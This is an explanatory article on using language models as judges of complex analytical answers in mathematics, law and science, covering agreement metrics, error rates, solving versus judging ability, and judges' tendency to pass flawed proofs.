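# Language models as judges of complex analysis: their limits, and what reference answers, rubrics and panels add

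## What a model judge does and how its grades are checked

A model judge is a language model that grades another language model's writing. Evaluators turned to model judges because older automatic measures grade open-ended answers poorly. BLEU and ROUGE, two of the best known, count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text, so a correct answer in different words scores badly. Human graders can recognise such an answer, but they are slow and, where the subject calls for a lawyer or a mathematician, expensive. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, records uses well beyond benchmarks, including training new models. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automated evaluation, often with a language model as the grader, as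 increasingly central to how organisations compare AI systems. Model judges have the most difficulty with long analytical answers in mathematics, law, finance and science.

### The prompt and the grade

An evaluator writes a prompt with the question, a response and grading instructions. The model that wrote the response is called the candidate. The judge replies with a grade, usually after a few lines of explanation. Li and colleagues write the procedure as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, each C is a response and R is the result, which may be a score, a ranking or a choice of the best response.

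*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an early template for a model judge. The template contains an instruction to be impartial, a list of qualities to weigh (including accuracy, depth and helpfulness), and a request for a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format. It contains no correct answer, so the judge has to rely on what it can work out itself. Evaluators call this reference-free grading.

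That template is for single grading, in which the judge sees one response. In pairwise grading, the judge sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise verdicts tend to match human choices more closely because each response gives the judge something to compare the other with, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes in a review of earlier work. Pairwise grading also takes more judgments. Ten candidates need ten single gradings per question but 45 pairwise comparisons, or 90 if the evaluator shows every pair in both orders. Evaluators show both orders because of position bias, a tendency to favour the response in a particular place in the prompt. Length bias is a similar tendency to favour the longer response.

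Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss small differences between responses and may shift when the evaluator changes the judge model. Single scores and pairwise comparisons can also contradict each other. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), another survey, describes a judge that scores one response 5 and another 4, then does not prefer the first when it compares them directly. For analytical work, the more important difference is that a pairwise verdict is only relative, so one response can win even if both reach a wrong conclusion.

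### What makes an answer complex

A complex analytical answer has several steps that depend on one another. Checking them takes specialist knowledge, and often more than one conclusion is acceptable. In a mathematical proof, one false line can invalidate everything after it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) therefore treats grading student solutions as a matter of logical validity, missing intermediate steps and partial credit. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), seven academic lawyers, each covering one subject, assessed whether an answer spotted the issues, analysed the law, applied it to the facts and argued coherently. *FinTradeBench* (2026) points out that plausible language in financial answers can hide a wrong quantity.

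The range of acceptable answers is the hardest part to handle. Two adequate solutions to a legal case may be worded very differently, and experts do not always agree on what makes a solution good. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Thai examiners split between two coherent readings wherever the marking rules did not cover a point.

Evaluators have three main ways to help a judge with such material. A reference answer is an answer to the question, included in the judge's prompt as a standard of comparison. A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with points, that the judge uses to score the response. A panel is a group of judges whose grades the evaluator combines by vote, mean or median. Evaluators often use these together. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, gives a reference solution to three judges from different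 developers, including GPT-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and takes the median of their grades.

### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

The best-known evidence for model judges dates from 2023 and concerns ordinary chat. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, ranging from writing and roleplay to mathematics and coding. Six models answered the questions, and GPT-4 was the strongest of them. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the first-turn figures were 66% and 63%.

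This finding holds for preferences but does not extend far beyond them. Voters chose the chat answer they liked better, often between models of very unequal strength. Agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so the average depends on how many easy pairs the set contains.

The same paper's results on correctness were much less encouraging. In a small test with ten mathematics questions, each judged with the two candidate answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. One question was about a customer who buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. The candidates answered $115 and $295. GPT-4 correctly listed the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second candidate right. It had reached $280 when given the question alone.

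GPT-4 is long out of date as a judge, but the gap between preference and correctness has outlived it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges in March and April 2026 on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items whose labels record which response is objectively correct. On MT-Bench all 21 fell between 79% and 85% agreement. On JudgeBench they ranged from 65% to 96%. GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, were nearly level on the first test, at 83% and 85%; on the second they scored 67% and 96%. An evaluator who chose between them on MT-Bench would have had almost no reason to prefer either. (The comparison is not perfectly fair to every judge, since the researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of seven of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro included.)

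### Agreement, kappa and the two error rates

Even when the labels record correctness, a percentage of agreement can flatter a judge. Suppose experts have graded 100 responses and found 80 of them correct. A judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 80% of the time without reading a word. A second judge does some actual sorting:

| | Experts: correct (80) | Experts: wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
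| Judge passes | 76 | 10 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 10 |

It agrees with the experts on 76 + 10 = 86 responses. Cohen's kappa discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept its own pass rate but handed out the passes at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The second judge passes 86% of responses and the experts pass 80%, so by chance both would pass 0.86 × 0.80 = 0.688 of them and both would fail 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.028. Chance agreement is therefore 0.716. Observed agreement is 0.86, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716), or about 0.51. For the judge that passes everything, chance agreement is 0.80, the same as its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0.

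A kappa of 0.51 counts as "moderate" on one common, though rather arbitrary, scale. The error rates show the judge's mistakes more directly. It fails 4 of the 80 correct responses, a false rejection rate of 5%, and passes 10 of the 20 wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of 50%.

If the same judge grades harder questions, on which only 20 responses in 100 are correct, and its two error rates stay the same, it passes 19 correct responses and 40 wrong ones. Agreement drops from 86% to 59% and kappa from 0.51 to about 0.26. About two thirds of the responses it passes are now wrong, compared with fewer than one in eight before. The judge is as good at telling right from wrong as it was, and these figures changed only because the mix of answers did. This is one reason why validating a judge on easy material is weak evidence of how it will perform on hard material. The calculation also favors the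 judge, because it assumes that harder questions don't raise its error rates.

It also shows a defect in kappa. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object that kappa depends on how common each class is, and that it was designed to measure consistency between two labellers, whereas someone choosing a judge wants accuracy against a known truth. They prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct responses passed and the share of wrong responses failed. Here that is (95% + 50%) / 2 = 72.5% for both sets of questions. Balanced accuracy varies less than kappa with the mix of correct and wrong responses, but it doesn't show whether a judge tends to pass wrong responses or fail correct ones, so for most purposes it is more useful to report the two rates separately.

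Published comparisons of agreement and kappa also need care. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Part of the gap probably arises because their 85% leaves out pairs that the human voters called a tie, while their kappa seems to include them. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would correspond to raw agreement of about 65%, close to the 66% that the MT-Bench paper reported with ties counted.

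In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) measured how often a model judge accepts missing content and how often it rejects content that is present. Zhu built short answers to science questions from known parts, so that each answer contained a known subset of ten checklist items. Zhu often replaced a missing item with a sentence on a neighbouring point. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from October 2025, then judged each item present or absent. Across 180 answers it was wrong on only 4.7% of items, but it accepted 10.4% of the absent items and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones, so nearly all its mistakes raised the candidate's score. These items are small, checkable claims, and a judge has far more room for error with a long argument.

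### Consistency and validity

Calculating either error rate requires trusted labels, which cost money. A cheaper check is to run the judge several times on the same response and see whether the grade changes. This measures consistency but not validity, which is whether the judge grades what the evaluator meant it to grade. An examiner who marked essays by the neatness of the handwriting could be perfectly consistent, but the marks would not be a valid measure of the essays' quality. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where psychologists and educational testers have long used it.

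*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) tested whether consistent judges also agree with people, using two models small enough to run on a local machine, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Nine people scored 300 answers to 100 questions from 0 to 100, in five categories ranging from factual knowledge to writing. Each judge scored every answer three times under one rubric. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. But their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average human score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relation. Disagreement among the people cannot explain this, since the scores of any two people correlated at 0.967 on average. Both judges were too generous, LLaMA-3-8B by 23 points and Qwen2.5-7B by nearly 10. On mathematics, LLaMA-3-8B's scores had almost no linear relation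 to the human scores (0.026). The two judges also agreed with each other (0.531) more than either agreed with the people.

The gap may not be the same size for current frontier judges, because both models in the study were small and were old by late 2026. The answers they graded came from a version of GPT-2, a far weaker model, and had a median length of 77 characters. None resembled a legal opinion. The study does show that a judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still grade poorly.

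As Zhu observes, repeated runs of one prompt reveal only the random variation in how a model generates text. They don't expose a fixed error, because it recurs in every run. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, 0.992 out of 1, but also the worst position bias, with choices that departed by 19 percentage points from an even split between the two positions. Length bias was close to zero in all 21 judges under the one prompt they used.

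A more demanding check is to change the response and see whether the grade changes when it should. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, had seven judges assess whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then made small edits to the claims. Some edits altered only format, register or word order. Others made the claim broader or more confident, which three human annotators checked. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Some of that insensitivity comes from requiring stability, because the researchers compared the judges at cut-offs where at least 90% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. The judges' uneven response to the other edits is harder to excuse. Extending a claim to a new domain changed the verdict 44.5% of the time, but deleting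 a hedge such as "may", which can be the whole error in an analytical answer, did so only 21% of the time.

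## Whether a judge can grade an answer it could not have produced

The simplest objection to model judges is that, without a reference answer or a rubric, they cannot reliably grade responses to questions they could not have answered themselves. To grade a response for correctness, a judge has to tell whether its claims are right, and without such help it can rely only on the knowledge it would use to answer the question. If the objection holds, reference-free grading is unreliable on questions near the limit of what the best models can do, which are often the questions evaluators care about most.

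According to the argument, a judge must be able to solve a question to grade it well, but this ability does not guarantee good grading. GPT-4 reached $280 for the books on its own but then accepted an answer of $295, so it failed to use a solution it could produce, which is a separate problem. Refuting the argument would require a judge that grades well on questions it cannot answer.

### Checking and finding

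Checking an answer often takes much less knowledge than finding it, so a judge may be able to grade an answer it could not have produced. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 may require trying two dozen prime numbers, but confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes a single multiplication. The difference in effort grows quickly as the numbers get larger.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, give factoring and dual certificates, which come from optimisation, as examples of this asymmetry. Suppose a firm earns 3x + 2y from making x units of one product and y of another, where x + y cannot exceed 4 and x cannot exceed 3. A response claims that the firm can earn at most 11. A judge can confirm by substitution that x = 3 and y = 1 earns 11. Doubling the first limit and adding the second gives 3x + 2y ≤ 8 + 3 = 11, which proves that no other plan earns more. The multipliers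 2 and 1 are the certificate, and a judge can check them without knowing how to find them. If the response leaves them out, the judge has to find them, so how easy a claim is to check depends partly on what the response includes.

Some claims in analytical answers are easier to check than to produce. A judge can put a root back into an equation, test a proposed counterexample, re-add a column of figures, or look for a quoted sentence in a contract supplied with the question. Checking other claims requires much of the knowledge needed to write them. To confirm that a legal opinion has missed no issue, a judge has to know what the issues are, which is much of the work of writing the opinion. Deciding whether a discount rate suits a company takes the same expertise as choosing one. Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose fall somewhere in between. The judge can check the written steps, but authors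 skip some, and the judge then has to decide whether the gap is harmless.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar division across nine benchmarks. Filtering answers through a judge helped most with Sudoku, 3SAT logic puzzles and school mathematics. It helped less with common sense, social science and natural science, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. They also count matrix multiplication among the tasks without a shortcut for checking. Computer scientists have had one since the 1970s (multiply both sides of the equation by a random vector and compare the results), but it helps only if the judge uses it.

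Newer models show a similar but less consistent pattern. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the answers. In mathematics, 77% of the answers that the procedure selected as trustworthy were correct, compared with 28% of the rest. In biology and medicine, the figures were 50% and 33%. In chemistry they were 78% and 29%, but in engineering the selected answers were correct less often than the rest, at 31% and 56%. Chemistry and engineering had only about 25 questions each, so neither result is strong evidence.

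*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compares model marks with human marks for structured questions, plots and short essays. The models ranked the structured answers much as people did, because the criteria referred to things a marker could see in the response. On essays, the models' ranking had no detectable relation to the human ranking. The human markers also agreed poorly with each other on the essays, so the result may be due as much to the task as to the models.

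Facts give the clearest evidence against the argument, because recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight small open models on sentences about invented entities, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to tell whether a statement of a fact was true before they could state the fact themselves. GPT-5.4 had the same gap on real basketball scores. For games from around 2013, it gave the right score only half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong score for the same game, it would therefore accept only the right one 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2% of the time (0.20 × 0.12).

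So a judge can grade some answers that it could not have produced. Those answers are single facts, though, while an analytical answer combines many facts with inferences from them. Also, when Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A judge with this weakness might pass a legal answer that relies on a repealed rule.

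### Fifteen models as solvers and judges

Zhou and colleagues measured how a model's ability to judge multi-step answers depends on its ability to solve the problems itself. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model both answered problems and judged answers on 12 benchmarks, which supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 problems of reasoning from text. Every problem had a known answer, which the judges did not see.

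Each model attempted each problem 64 times. Its pass rate on a problem is the fraction of attempts that succeeded, and its solving ability is its average pass rate over a set of problems. A problem's difficulty score is the average pass rate of all 15 models on it, so a higher score means an easier problem. The judges then graded eight responses by each candidate to each problem, half of them correct where the samples allowed.

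Judges recognised correct responses less often on harder problems, but their success at catching wrong responses showed no clear trend. The judges' written reasoning partly explains the false rejections. Many judges solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems they were more likely to reject a correct response because it disagreed with their own mistake. Another model read the reasoning and found such a mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, which leaves most of them unexplained.

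Judges did not also get steadily worse at catching wrong responses, and a simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge always solves the problem itself and passes a response only if the two answers match. Let s be the chance that the judge's answer is right, and let c be the chance that, when the judge and the candidate are both wrong, they have the same wrong answer. If the judge's success doesn't depend on the candidate's, the judge passes correct responses at a rate of s and wrong ones at a rate of (1 − s) × c.

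| Judge's chance of solving (s) | Chance of a shared error (c) | Correct responses passed | Wrong responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 30% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 30% | 42% |

When shared errors are rare, a judge that cannot solve the problem still rejects most wrong responses, because its own wrong answer usually differs from the response's. Those rejections are correct by luck, and most of the judge's mistakes are rejections of correct responses. When shared errors are common, it accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones. This might also explain why judges in the study did worse than chance on hard problems that required reasoning from text. Most of those problems were multiple-choice, and one tempting option can mislead both the judge and the model that answered. A long essay may have no final answer to compare, which makes lucky rejections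 less likely.

Real judges do more than compare answers, since they caught a smaller share of the errors made by stronger candidates. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared candidates on problems that every candidate had got wrong at least once, so easier questions for one candidate cannot explain the gap. They attribute it to the kind of error. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes, while a strong model that misses a case early on often reasons coherently from there to a wrong conclusion. For anyone grading the best current models, this is a more serious problem than difficulty, because a judge that was adequate for last year's candidates may accept far more of this year's mistakes.

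Across all problems, better solvers were better judges, and the relation was close to linear, but it varied with difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, with an average pass rate of 0.4 to 0.5, solving ability and balanced accuracy rose together, with a correlation above 0.9. On easy problems they also rose together at first, but once solving ability passed about 0.9, small further gains brought large improvements in judging. On hard problems, with pass rates from 0.1 to 0.3, solving ability made little difference. Balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% (chance is 50%) in mathematics and stayed flat in the other subjects.

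In practice, using a bigger judge may add very little. When Zhou and colleagues used judges to filter candidates' mathematics answers, GPT-4o had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems or with the strongest candidates, because neither helped much. Both models are old now. The flat line on hard problems may also partly reflect the choice of models. None of the 15 was good at those problems, so we can't tell from the study how a judge that solved most of them would have done.

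### Judges from another model family

In the simplified judge above, shared errors did as much harm as weak solving. Lu and colleagues tested something similar by comparing three arrangements, in which a model checks its own answers, answers from other models in its family (such as a larger and a smaller Llama), or answers from another family. They used 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families.

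Their measure is verifier gain, the accuracy of the answers that the judge passes minus the accuracy of all the candidate's answers. In the earlier worked example, the candidate was right 80% of the time, and the judge passed 76 correct responses and 10 wrong ones. That made 88% of the passed responses correct, a gain of about 8 percentage points. On the harder set, the candidate was right 20% of the time, and the judge passed 19 correct responses and 40 wrong ones. That made 32% of the passed responses correct, a gain of about 12 points. A judge that passes everything has a gain of zero, no matter how often it agrees with experts.

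Judges from another model family gave the largest gains, and models that checked their own answers gave the smallest. Better solvers were no better at improving their own results. They were more likely to accept wrong answers of their own or from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Training for reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' solving accuracy by 35.4% on average and made them more useful as judges for other families, but it also made them more inclined to accept their own wrong answers.

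One explanation for part of this is that Qwen3 models already check their work while they solve, so a separate check has fewer errors left to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appear in 96% of their outputs, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. But judges also accepted more of another model's wrong answers the more closely that model's solutions resembled their own in wording and content. An excellent solver can therefore be a poor judge for a particular candidate. Whether the judge can solve the problems that the candidate gets wrong matters more than how many it can solve overall.

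### Whether solving ability is the cause

A correlation between solving and judging doesn't show that one causes the other. Hard questions could make both harder to do well, and a generally better model could be better at both.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this item by item in *Do Before You Judge*. Eleven judges from 2024 and the first half of 2025 answered questions from 21 tasks, then marked three other models' answers to the same questions as correct or incorrect. On MMLU-Pro, a college-level multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89 as a judge on questions it could answer and 33 on questions it couldn't, which at first seems to support the argument strongly.

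That score is F1, which combines the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct answers it accepts. It depends heavily on how many of the answers are correct. A judge that marks everything correct has an F1 of 89 when 80% of the answers are right and 33 when 20% are. Questions that one model can answer tend to be answerable by others too, so a difference in the share of correct answers could produce much of the gap.

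Separating the items by whether the candidate was right removes that problem. Averaged over the eleven judges, the results on MMLU-Pro were:

| | Candidate right: judge accepts | Candidate wrong: judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge can answer the question | 94% | 62% |
| Judge cannot answer it | 71% | 41% |

Lin and colleagues summarise the remaining link with a partial correlation. Let G record whether the judge answers correctly, J whether it grades correctly, and A whether the candidate is right. Then

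partial correlation = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

where each r is an ordinary correlation between two of these. If r_GJ is 0.40 and the other two are both 0.50, the partial correlation is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20, so half of the apparent link disappears. In 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset that the paper reports in detail, the figure was below 0.3, and it never reached 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

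That conclusion seems too strong. Correlations between yes-or-no outcomes can be low even when the difference in rates is large. Judges were about 1.5 times as likely to catch a wrong answer when they could answer the question themselves, and all eleven did better on questions they could answer. But the table also shows that they still passed 38% of the wrong answers to those questions.

One problem is that judges don't fully use their knowledge when grading. When the researchers put each judge's own answer into its prompt as a reference, the partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average. The quality of the grading then depended more on the quality of the judge's answer, which could make the grading better or worse. On MMLU-Pro, adding the answer improved the grading only for judges that could answer more than about half the questions correctly.

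Difficulty could still be a common cause. A hard question makes the judge more likely to answer wrongly, and it may also make the candidate's mistake harder to spot, even for a judge that knows the answer. Comparing many models on the same questions deals with that. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did so with 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Eleven models wrote proofs for these problems and also graded 91 proofs by other models. A judge got credit only if both its verdict and its reasons matched the experts'. Better provers rejected more of the invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.784. They also tended to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.492), so proving ability correlated only weakly with a combined score for both (0.214). GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, was the best prover at 62%, but it accepted only 53% of valid proofs. GLM-5.2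 proved 36% of the problems and had the best combined score.

The comparison covers only eleven models, and general ability could still be a common cause. To isolate the effect of knowledge, an experimenter has to change what the judge knows while keeping the judge and the question the same. One experiment with finance questions does this by supplying the answer. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made a similar change in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. They planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and measured agreement with a form of kappa that gives more weight to large differences in marks. Two experts reached 0.76. Judges that saw only the problem and the solution, and so had to solve and grade at once, reached 0.53 at best. Adding a reference solution and a marking scheme raised their agreement by 0.06 on average, but all stayed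 below 0.70.

So missing knowledge causes some bad grading. On these proofs, though, giving judges the solution improved their grading only slightly on average, and some smaller judges, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed less with the experts when they had it.

### Solving a problem and missing the error

Kong and colleagues sorted the mistakes that GPT-5.5, one of the best provers, made when writing proofs and when grading them. Its own proofs mostly failed because it chose a wrong approach or misread the problem. Of the 94 that failed, only 26 did so through faulty reasoning and two through structural faults such as an incomplete argument. When it graded other models' proofs, it passed 112 invalid ones, 99 of which contained faulty reasoning or structural faults. It often missed incomplete arguments, which were rare in its own proofs.

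The comparison somewhat exaggerates the point, because weaker models' proofs contain more reasoning and structural errors for a judge to miss. But GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, and it was too strict in 94 of those cases, treating a customary omission or unusual notation as a real fault. That is hard to attribute to ignorance of the mathematics. A grader needs to know how much a proof may leave out, and solving problems doesn't obviously teach that.

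*RealMath-Eval* describes two cases in which the judge named the student's key mistake but still awarded too many points. The human experts enforced the steps that the marking rules required, while the judge gave credit for a plausible approach or a correct final answer.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes two more ways judges miss errors. In the first, the judge repeats the candidate's faulty reasoning and confirms it. In the second, the judge fills a gap in the proof with its own argument, then passes the proof as if the candidate had supplied that argument. A judge that can solve the problem may be especially prone to the second error, because it can fill the gap easily. More solving ability would then make the grading worse unless the judge kept track of which steps were its own.

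### How far the limit has moved

In April 2026, Naik and colleagues studied how much ability a judge of proofs needs. They compared two then-frontier models (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with four smaller open models (gpt-oss at 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 at 35 and 122 billion). The judges marked model-written proofs of olympiad-level problems as correct or incorrect, with no reference solution or rubric, and the researchers compared the verdicts with expert grades.

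Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the smallest Qwen3.5 to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so even the weakest judge was far above chance. That gap is narrow for models so different in size. If judging depended entirely on solving, we would expect a much wider one, because frontier models are much stronger solvers. The 2025 judges could not get past about 65% on hard mathematics, but they graded different problems, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, models can now grade olympiad proofs well above chance without a reference.

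Almost all of the difference came from false acceptances, which Naik and colleagues call false negatives because they count finding an error as the positive result. On average, the smaller models' false acceptance rate was 13.3 percentage points higher than the frontier models', while their false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models also changed their verdicts more often when they graded the same proof again.

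The researchers then tested whether the smaller models lacked the mathematics to find the errors. They had Claude Code, a coding agent, search for prompts that would lead gpt-oss-120b to the actual error in each of 140 flawed proofs. The 12 resulting prompts included one to look for steps that didn't follow, one to try to disprove each lemma with a simple counterexample, and one to repair the proof and fail it if it needed repair. The last used the judge's habit of filling gaps to detect errors. For all but a handful of the proofs, at least one prompt led the model to the right error.

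This is good evidence that gpt-oss-120b could recognise those errors, but grading also requires accepting correct proofs. The strictest single prompt caught only 108 of the 140 errors, and a judge that fails a proof whenever any of 12 prompts raises an objection will also fail many correct proofs, since some of the prompts rejected up to 37.3% of them. The researchers therefore built a more balanced set of prompts and accepted a proof only if at least 8 of 12 gradings passed it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models with a single prompt. The model's mathematical ability had not changed, so its earlier score had understated what it could check.

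gpt-oss-120b grades less reliably on Kong and colleagues' harder problems, at least with an ordinary prompt. It could prove only 6% of their doctoral-level problems, and it correctly identified what was wrong in just 32% of the invalid proofs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5. For this smaller model, the argument that a judge must be able to solve a problem to grade answers to it is now much weaker for olympiad problems, but it still describes the model's grading of doctoral ones fairly well.

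## Why judges tend to pass wrong answers

The small judges in Naik and colleagues' study did worse than the frontier models mainly because they passed flawed proofs more often. Zhu's checklist judge also made nearly all its mistakes in the candidate's favour, and both of Tiwari's judges scored answers well above the human average. Errors in the same direction do more damage than you would expect from their number, because collecting more grades doesn't remove them.

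### Random error and leniency

Suppose a judge scores responses from 0 to 1, and each score differs from the expert's by a random amount, typically about 0.2 in either direction. Over 400 responses these errors largely cancel, and the average score is off by only about 0.2 / √400 = 0.01. If the judge also scores every response 0.1 too high, the average will be about 0.1 too high, and scoring more responses won't reduce that error.

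Judges often have both faults. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) examined 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, using single grading and no reference answers. The rating of a response changed from run to run, which an evaluator can smooth out by averaging repeated gradings. The ratings also crowded near the top of the scale, which averaging doesn't fix. Crowding makes it hard for a judge to distinguish a good response from a better one, but it doesn't prove leniency, since the responses may have been good.

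Leniency does limited harm if it treats all candidates alike. Let a be the share of a candidate's responses that are correct, r the judge's false rejection rate and f its false acceptance rate. Then

pass rate = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f

Take two candidates. A is right 70% of the time and B 60%, and the judge fails 5% of correct responses whoever wrote them.

| | Wrong responses passed (A / B) | A's pass rate | B's pass rate |
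|---|---|---|---|
| Same leniency to both | 40% / 40% | 78.5% | 73% |
| More lenient to B | 20% / 60% | 72.5% | 81% |

If the judge is equally lenient to both candidates, A's lead shrinks from 10 points to 5.5. When the judge is more lenient to B, the weaker candidate, B wins by 8.5 points. Luck would still occasionally put A first on a test of 100 questions, but almost never on one of 10,000, so a bigger test only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

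### Seven judges and 272 proof problems

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of leniency in advanced mathematics. It contains 272 proof problems at late undergraduate and early graduate level, in ten disciplines from analysis to graph theory, each reworded by hand so that models could not simply recall a published solution. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs in total: OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

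Forty-eight experts, who had all completed at least doctoral coursework, spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. They gave full credit to any complete proof, even if it used a different approach from the reference solution.

Seven judge models released between December 2024 and December 2025 then graded the same proofs under two rubrics. The expert rubric allowed proofs to skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course-specific rubric required proofs to follow textbook definitions and deducted points for advanced theorems used without derivation. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted both rubrics, and human experts revised them.

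The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues give these figures for three of the judges, except that the first two entries in the last column follow from the formula above:

| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Valid proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |

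DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, but partly because its mistakes offset one another. Out of 1,000 proofs with the same mix of valid and flawed work, it would pass about 128 of the 323 flawed proofs and fail about 83 of the 677 valid ones. It would pass only about 45 proofs too many overall, but misgrade more than 200. A judge's pass rate can therefore be nearly correct even when many of its individual grades are wrong.

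The false acceptance rates make the grading look somewhat worse than it was. Experts gave many flawed proofs, especially in analysis, a score of 0.75 because the structure was sound apart from a subtle gap, such as confusing pointwise with uniform convergence. If a judge gives such a proof 0.9, its score is only 0.15 too high, but it has accepted a flawed proof. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores differed from the experts' by 0.13 on average. Still, someone who needs to know whether a theorem has been proved needs a judge that catches the gap in the proof.

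Gonzalez and colleagues name four judges that inflated scores. In the discipline where each judge's inflation was greatest, Claude Opus 4.5 scored proofs an average of 0.18 above the experts, DeepSeek-V3 0.20, Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.36. Each judge's overall inflation was smaller. The four include the three oldest of the seven judges, which suggests that newer models inflate scores less, although Claude Opus 4.5 was among the newest.

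The list leaves out GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. GPT-5.2 Pro matched the experts most closely across the disciplines, while Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4 gave slightly lower marks than the experts in algorithms. Even so, GPT-5.2 Pro was lenient. It passed more than a third of the flawed proofs, and its pass rate was six points above the experts'.

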